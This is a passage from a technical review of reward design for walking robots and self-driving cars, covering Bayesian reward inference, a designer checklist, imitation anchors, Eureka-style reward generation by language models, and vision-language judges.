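Here φ̃ counts what the robot encounters when it follows the written reward on the designer's training map, such as the number of dirt and grass squares it crosses. The product w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, and β is higher when the designer is assumed to be more skilled. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

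The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava. Every path on it has a lava count of zero, so the written reward provides no information about the weight on lava, which could be −10, 0 or +10. The robot samples plausible weights and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward under them. On a test map with 5 percent lava, it goes around the lava because the weight could be −10.

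The method also avoided some reward hacking. In one test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but certain new squares resembled the target in only one sensor's readings. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for those squares, while the cautious robot chose a target that both sensors detected.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. A car built this way might brake for a drifting plastic bag. It would also need a default behaviour for when it is unsure. In the grid world, the best default was to imitate what the robot had done in training, which worked partly because the test maps resembled the training maps. The method also has to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, and it fails if the true reward is not among the candidates.

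The expert study partly supports this approach, because many of the rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But it also casts doubt on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption that the designer is nearly optimal and makes random errors, because most of the experts made the same systematic mistake of rating states in isolation.

Later methods keep this idea but require more from the designer. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined these rewards as evidence about a single true reward. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a computer choose which environment the designer should look at next. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or picking the ones that looked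 hardest. One useful environment, a road with only two other cars, looked easy but made the self-driving car crash.

### A procedure for designers

Knox and colleagues wrote their eight checks for driving, but most apply equally well to walking robots. The list below puts them in the order a designer would need them, and step 2 combines the checks for missing and duplicated outcomes.

1. Before training, write down the reward, the discount factor, the termination conditions and the length of a time step.
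2. List the outcomes that matter to everyone the machine affects. Add any that the reward omits, and remove any that it counts twice.
3. Mark each term as an outcome or a hint. Keep the hints in a separate formula, and either give them potential form, justify them or drop them.
4. Collect about a dozen varied attempts, including a crash or a fall and a machine that never moves. Ask people to rank them, then calculate the returns. Correct the task reward wherever it contradicts a clear human preference.
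5. Calculate the failure rate at which acting and doing nothing earn the same return, and compare it with the rate that people would accept.
6. Train a policy. For each bad habit, calculate whether a corrected version of the same attempt would have earned more.
7. Before changing anything, decide whether the training run revealed something new about the task. If it did, change the task reward and repeat the earlier steps. If not, change only the hints or the training setup.

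Failing step 3, 4, 5 or 6 means the reward has a flaw, while failing any other step is only a warning. The experiments on overfitting suggest a test beyond the eight checks, retraining with a different algorithm or settings and trying the policy in unfamiliar traffic or terrain.

Only the ranking in step 4 has direct experimental support as a design aid. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a score. When there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs the reward and people rank the same way minus the number they rank differently, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked, but people would probably rank it below. The reward gets the other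 five of the six possible pairs right, so it would score (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 even though its one mistake is dangerous.

In that study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They were right 65 percent of the time with only the formulas and an expert's ranking of 12 attempts, and 93 percent when they also had the score. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the designer had the score, and 20 percent if not. The groups had only six and five members, and the difference narrowly passed a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Designers without the score could still compare returns pair by pair, so the study measured only the added value of summarizing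 the comparison in a score. Designers with the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

No study has yet shown that designers who use the other seven checks get better policies. The check for hints has indirect support, because humanoids trained with potential-based hints gave more consistent results than those trained with ordinary hints. The risk calculation in step 5 has less support, since nobody has reported training a car on a reward that passes it.

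## Can demonstrations or language models replace the hand-written reward?

People make predictable mistakes when they write rewards, so a designer might prefer to automate the job. An algorithm can learn from recordings of good driving or walking, or a language model can write the reward as code. Both approaches save a lot of work, but a person still has to define success.

### Inferring a reward from recordings

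*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function under which recorded behaviour scores at least as well as any alternative. In the simplest form, the designer lists features of a time step, such as speed and distance to the car ahead, and the algorithm finds a weight for each feature.

Many rewards explain the same recordings. If a driver stops at every red light, a penalty of 10 points for crossing on red explains this, and so does a penalty of 10,000. So does a penalty for entering a junction while cross traffic has priority, although it would lead to different behaviour at a light that is stuck on red. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every behaviour then scores equally well. The algorithm therefore needs a further assumption to pick one reward, and the designer has to supply it.

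The designer also chooses the features. If none of them records the colour of the traffic light, the algorithm has to fit the stops with something else, such as a penalty for crossing painted lines. A neural network can replace the list of features, but then it is hard to tell what it rewards. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, add that the method needs large, high-quality datasets and that the learned rewards often generalise poorly.

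Researchers have used demonstrations this way for walking robots since at least 2009. Ha and colleagues describe a US military research programme, completed that year, in which six teams programmed the same small four-legged robot, LittleDog, to cross rough ground. One team learned a cost map for path planning from demonstrations, and another used a related method to avoid tuning footstep costs by hand. Learning made up only a small part of the control software.

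### Adding human driving to a simple reward

A car can also learn without a reward by copying human drivers directly, which is called *imitation learning*. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. In one test in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car started near the edge of the road. A planner trained by imitation did not steer enough and drifted off, while the same planner trained through self-play slowed down and returned to its lane.

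Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) was an early large-scale attempt to combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. Its policy learned from recorded human driving and from a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how little human driving data would be enough. Their reward is +1 for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A policy trained on this reward alone may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, because the reward penalizes neither.

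To discourage this, they first train a small network, the *anchor*, to predict what the recorded driver did in each situation. They then freeze it and train the driving policy with PPO in self-play, adding a penalty for departing from the anchor:

λ · Σ τ(a|o) log[τ(a|o) / π(a|o)]

τ(a|o) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a after observation o, π(a|o) is the policy's probability for the same action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum over all actions is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the anchor gives an 80 percent chance of braking before a narrow gap and a 20 percent chance of driving on. A policy that brakes half the time has a divergence of 0.19, and one that brakes 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 3.2. The policy can still choose an unusual action if that action earns enough reward.

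Training ran for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The team tested the policies in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes in which every other road user followed a recorded path. It compared the policies with SMART, a leading imitation model.

| Training | Recorded driving used | Collisions caused by the car | Left the road | Realism score |
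|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | not given |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The realism score comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated driving with recorded driving on speed and acceleration, interactions with other road users, and position on the road. The score did not improve when the team gave the anchor more than 30 minutes of driving.

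Cars trained with the anchor also drove more like people by other measures. Under self-play alone, cars hurried, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. Their position along the road differed from the recorded driver's by 13.3 metres on average, compared with 5.6 metres for cars trained with the anchor. Collisions were also milder with the anchor, and the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent.

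Cars trained with the anchor had fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often. As a result, the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road barely changed, from 96.7 percent without the anchor to 96.8 percent with it. In the 200 hardest scenes, cars trained with an anchor still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time. The recorded road users could not react, so these tests provide little evidence of how real drivers would respond.

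The method uses more recorded data than the 30 minutes, since the maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play also come from Waymo's recordings. The anchor also does not correct the risk level in the written reward. If a parked car earns 0, a successful trip earns 1 and a crash loses 1, driving earns more on average than parking once the car succeeds on more than half its trips, even if it crashes on the rest.

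### A reward from a larger driving model

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, took the human influence from a much larger source. Their reference model had learned from the Waymo dataset to predict the movements of all the road users in a scene. The reward at each step is

r = r_task + α log π_ref(a|s)

where π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the reference model gives to the car's action, and α is a weight. With α at 1, an action that the model considers 50 percent likely subtracts 0.7 points, and one that it considers 1 percent likely subtracts 4.6. As in the work of Cornelisse and colleagues, a separate KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the human-like model.

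On the Waymo challenge, the policy scored 0.741 for realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the reference model. The policy was about 50 times smaller than the reference model and simulated traffic roughly ten times faster.

Chang and colleagues then tested which signals were responsible:

| Training signals | Realism score | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
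| Goal reward and human-like reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Collision and off-road penalties, and KL penalty | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| The same, with the human-like reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the KL penalty, and the human-like reward added almost nothing. This is probably because the reward favours the most probable action, while real drivers in the same situation do many different things. The KL penalty compares the whole range of actions, so it preserves that variety. With the KL penalty in place, the team could drop the reward for reaching a destination, but they kept the penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

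The reference model did not have to be very good. A version a tenth of the size, with a realism score of 0.64, still produced a policy that scored 0.73. This agrees with the finding that 30 minutes of driving is enough for an anchor. The two papers' realism scores are not directly comparable because their simulators and training lengths differ.

A higher realism score also does not always mean better driving. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car lost points for being in the wrong place, although it stayed on the road throughout. Chang and colleagues add that when sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, simulated cars score higher if they crash too. SMART, which had the highest realism score in the 30-minute study, caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy.

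### Eureka: rewards written as code

Language models offer a way to get a reward without recordings. The best-known system is from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*. It automates the usual cycle of trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each one that runs.
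3. A success score, which people have written for the task, grades each policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score, and a record of how each reward term changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Each search repeats the cycle five times, and each task gets five searches, so one task can require up to 400 training runs. The record of individual terms helps GPT-4 find the fault. For example, if a term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Without this record, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

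Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. Twenty of the tasks involved a pair of robot hands, and only a few involved walking. The human rewards came from the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the PPO settings had been tuned to suit those rewards, which gave them an advantage. But Eureka could choose among hundreds of trained policies using the same success score that decided the comparison. A human designer with the same computing budget and access to that score might also have produced better rewards.

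The success score did not capture everything people wanted. When a person described what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, Eureka produced a steadier but slightly slower gait. Most of the 20 people in a study preferred it to the gait with the best score.

### DrEureka: from simulation to a real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tried the method on a real Unitree Go1 robot, with a target speed of 2 m/s on a 5-metre track. It added an instruction to include reward terms for safety, such as smooth and stable movement. A language model also chose how much to randomise the simulator's physics, after tests showed which friction values, masses and other settings the first policy could handle.

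The team varied the reward and the randomisation separately, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from:

| Reward written by | Physics randomisation chosen by | Real speed |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 1.32 m/s |
| Language model, no safety instruction | None | 0 m/s |
| Language model, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 m/s |
| Language model, with safety instruction | People | 1.35 m/s |
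| Language model, with safety instruction | Language model, average of 16 choices | 1.66 m/s |
| Language model, with safety instruction | Language model, best of 16 choices | 1.83 m/s |

With the same human-chosen randomisation, the language model's reward and the human reward gave almost the same speed, so most of DrEureka's advantage over the human design came from better randomisation. The comparison also slightly favours DrEureka, because the human reward had to train a policy for a range of speeds, while the test used only one.

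The safety instruction made the largest difference. Without it, the search did not favor protecting the motors, because a simulated robot can score higher by overworking them. The resulting policy did not walk at all on the real robot.

Ma and colleagues then used DrEureka for a task with no existing human design, balancing on a yoga ball. The real robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the lab, loosely strapped to a support, and for more than four minutes in outdoor trials. This task shows the method's practical appeal better than the speed comparison does, because nobody had to write and tune a reward for an unfamiliar task.

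### What later systems have added

Researchers soon adapted the method to driving. *REvolve* (2024) used human feedback to grade the driving that GPT-4's rewards produced, so it needed no success formula. Peng and colleagues had several vision-language models write the reward and choose increasingly difficult traffic, and used the share of successful trips as the success score. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined written instructions, a vision-language model's preferences and human feedback. Its racing agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent for the same game.

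*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to propose rules about the order and timing of a four-legged robot's movements, but not the numbers in those rules. The method takes the numbers from expert recordings and drops any rule that the expert regularly breaks. So far, the resulting policies have walked only in simulation.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) gave Claude, an Anthropic AI model, control of more of the process. Over more than 70 experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, Claude read logs, edited the reward and terrain, started training runs and stopped the ones that hung. A human set broad goals, such as tuning a particular kind of policy. The best policy had a speed-tracking error of 0.263 and lasted until the time limit in 97 percent of episodes. Repeated runs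 on different graphics cards gave the same result.

The progress is harder to measure. The average reward rose from about 7 to 116 by the eighth round of experiments, but Claude had changed the reward, so the two numbers are on different scales. Claude had also removed boxes and stair-like shapes from the terrain because they made the simulator freeze. This was a sensible fix, but it meant the final robot faced a different task from the first. Four of the reward terms Claude tried came from public code written by people. Some of Claude's early penalties were so strong that every robot fell at once, a mistake human designers also make.

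*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides the most systematic evidence for humanoids. It compared six systems like Eureka, giving each the same amount of training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the differences among the others were mostly too small to be clear. Later rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language models mainly adjusted weights instead of redesigning the reward.

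None of these systems reliably produced natural movement. On the humanoid tasks, 70 of 73 ratings were the lowest possible for naturalness. Two of the study's authors gave the ratings, but the videos show robots flailing wildly, so other raters would probably agree. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. By contrast, the short hand-written reward of Seo and colleagues got real humanoids to walk.

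### Vision-language models as judges of driving

A model can also score the driving directly instead of writing a reward formula. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with about a billion parameters to do this. The model receives the car's front-camera view and speed, a navigation instruction and a proposed path. It writes out its reasoning and then gives seven scores.

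Five of the scores are the parts of the PDM score, the rule-based measure described earlier. A simulator calculates those parts from exact positions, so it needs detailed labels for every scene. The judge needs only a camera image, so it could be useful for the much larger amount of unlabelled driving video.

The other two scores cover gaps in the PDM score. One checks whether the car follows its directions, because a car that misses its exit but drives safely can still get a high PDM score. The other checks whether the car runs red lights or crosses solid lines.

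Without special training, general vision-language models judged paths poorly. A Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters was right about collisions 60 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the trained judge. The judge scored 98 percent on traffic law, but a larger Qwen model supplied the reference answers, so this score measures agreement with that model rather than with the law.

Chen and colleagues then used the judge as a reward. They started with a policy trained by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using one of three rewards. The table shows results on Bench2Drive, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator.

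| Reward | Driving score | Successful routes | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned judge | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-based PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based score plus the judge's two extra scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The judge improved the driving considerably, even though it had never been trained on this simulator, but the rule-based score improved it more. Combining the two worked best, so the evidence supports using the judge as a supplement more than as a replacement. The ranking was the same on NAVSIM, where a model with eight billion parameters scored 86.8 with the judge, 87.9 with the rules and 88.4 with both.

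The comfort score fell whichever reward was used, and it fell most with the reward that produced the highest driving score. Almost every path in the training data had the maximum comfort score, so both the rules and the judge provided little training signal for smoother driving.

Judges also depend on what the camera shows. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple arm movements, but only 0.26 for humanoids. Contact force is invisible on video, and forward speed is hard to judge when a robot is flailing. An automated judge once scored clips in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips.

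### What people still write

Each method moves the designer's choices somewhere else:

| Method | What the computer produces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Reward weights | Recordings, features, and an assumption for choosing among rewards |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of driving | A pull toward human-like actions | The goal reward, the collision and off-road penalties, the recordings, and the strength of the pull |
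| SPACeR | A similar pull from a larger model | Collision and off-road penalties, and the weights on human-likeness |
| Eureka | Reward code | The task description, the success score, and the PPO settings |
| DrEureka | Reward code and physics randomisation | The same, plus the safety instruction and a test of which physics settings are manageable |
| DriveReward | Scores for paths | The PDM rules behind most of its training labels, and the scale for offences, such as 0 for running a red light and 0.5 for crossing a solid line |

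A language model that rewrites only the reward leaves the termination rules as people wrote them. If those rules do not end the episode when the robot falls, the reward alone has to discourage falling.

The most important human contribution is the success score. It is usually easier to write than a full reward because it only has to grade a finished attempt, not guide an untrained policy. The success score defines the goal, and GPT-4 can rewrite the hints any number of times, so Eureka keeps the goal separate from the hints, as Knox and colleagues recommend.

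But the search can choose a bad reward if the success score is wrong. If driving is scored by the share of successful trips, a car that crashes on 5 percent of trips gets the same score as one that stops safely before finishing 5 percent of them. The search would be just as likely to choose a reward that produces the car that crashes.

### Does automated search overfit too?

An automated search can overfit, as manual tuning can, and it tries far more candidates. Suppose 80 reward functions are equally good, but luck in training moves each score up or down by about 5 points. The highest of the 80 scores will be about 12 points above average. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by training five new policies on each final reward before comparing it with the human-written one. Retraining removes lucky scores, but it does not help if the reward suits only one simulator or one learning algorithm.

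The Go1 result is the clearest case of a reward that suited only its simulator. The reward written without a safety instruction was the best found by a search in simulation, but the real robot's speed under its policy was 0 m/s. The rewards probably also depend on the training algorithm, because GPT-4 revises each one based on how one version of PPO learns from it. *DriveMind* (2025) similarly warns that REvolve's search over code can produce overfitted rewards.

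The search procedures themselves also often fail to carry over to other tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, many of them from published systems, and only four clearly helped across different tasks and methods. The researchers then tried 24 combinations on four robot-arm tasks and kept the best. Two versions of the resulting procedure ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and they kept those ranks when the researchers left out every task used in development. Searching over combinations can therefore find a procedure that works more widely, at least by the benchmarks' own scores. However, neither version consistently produced natural movement on the humanoid tasks.
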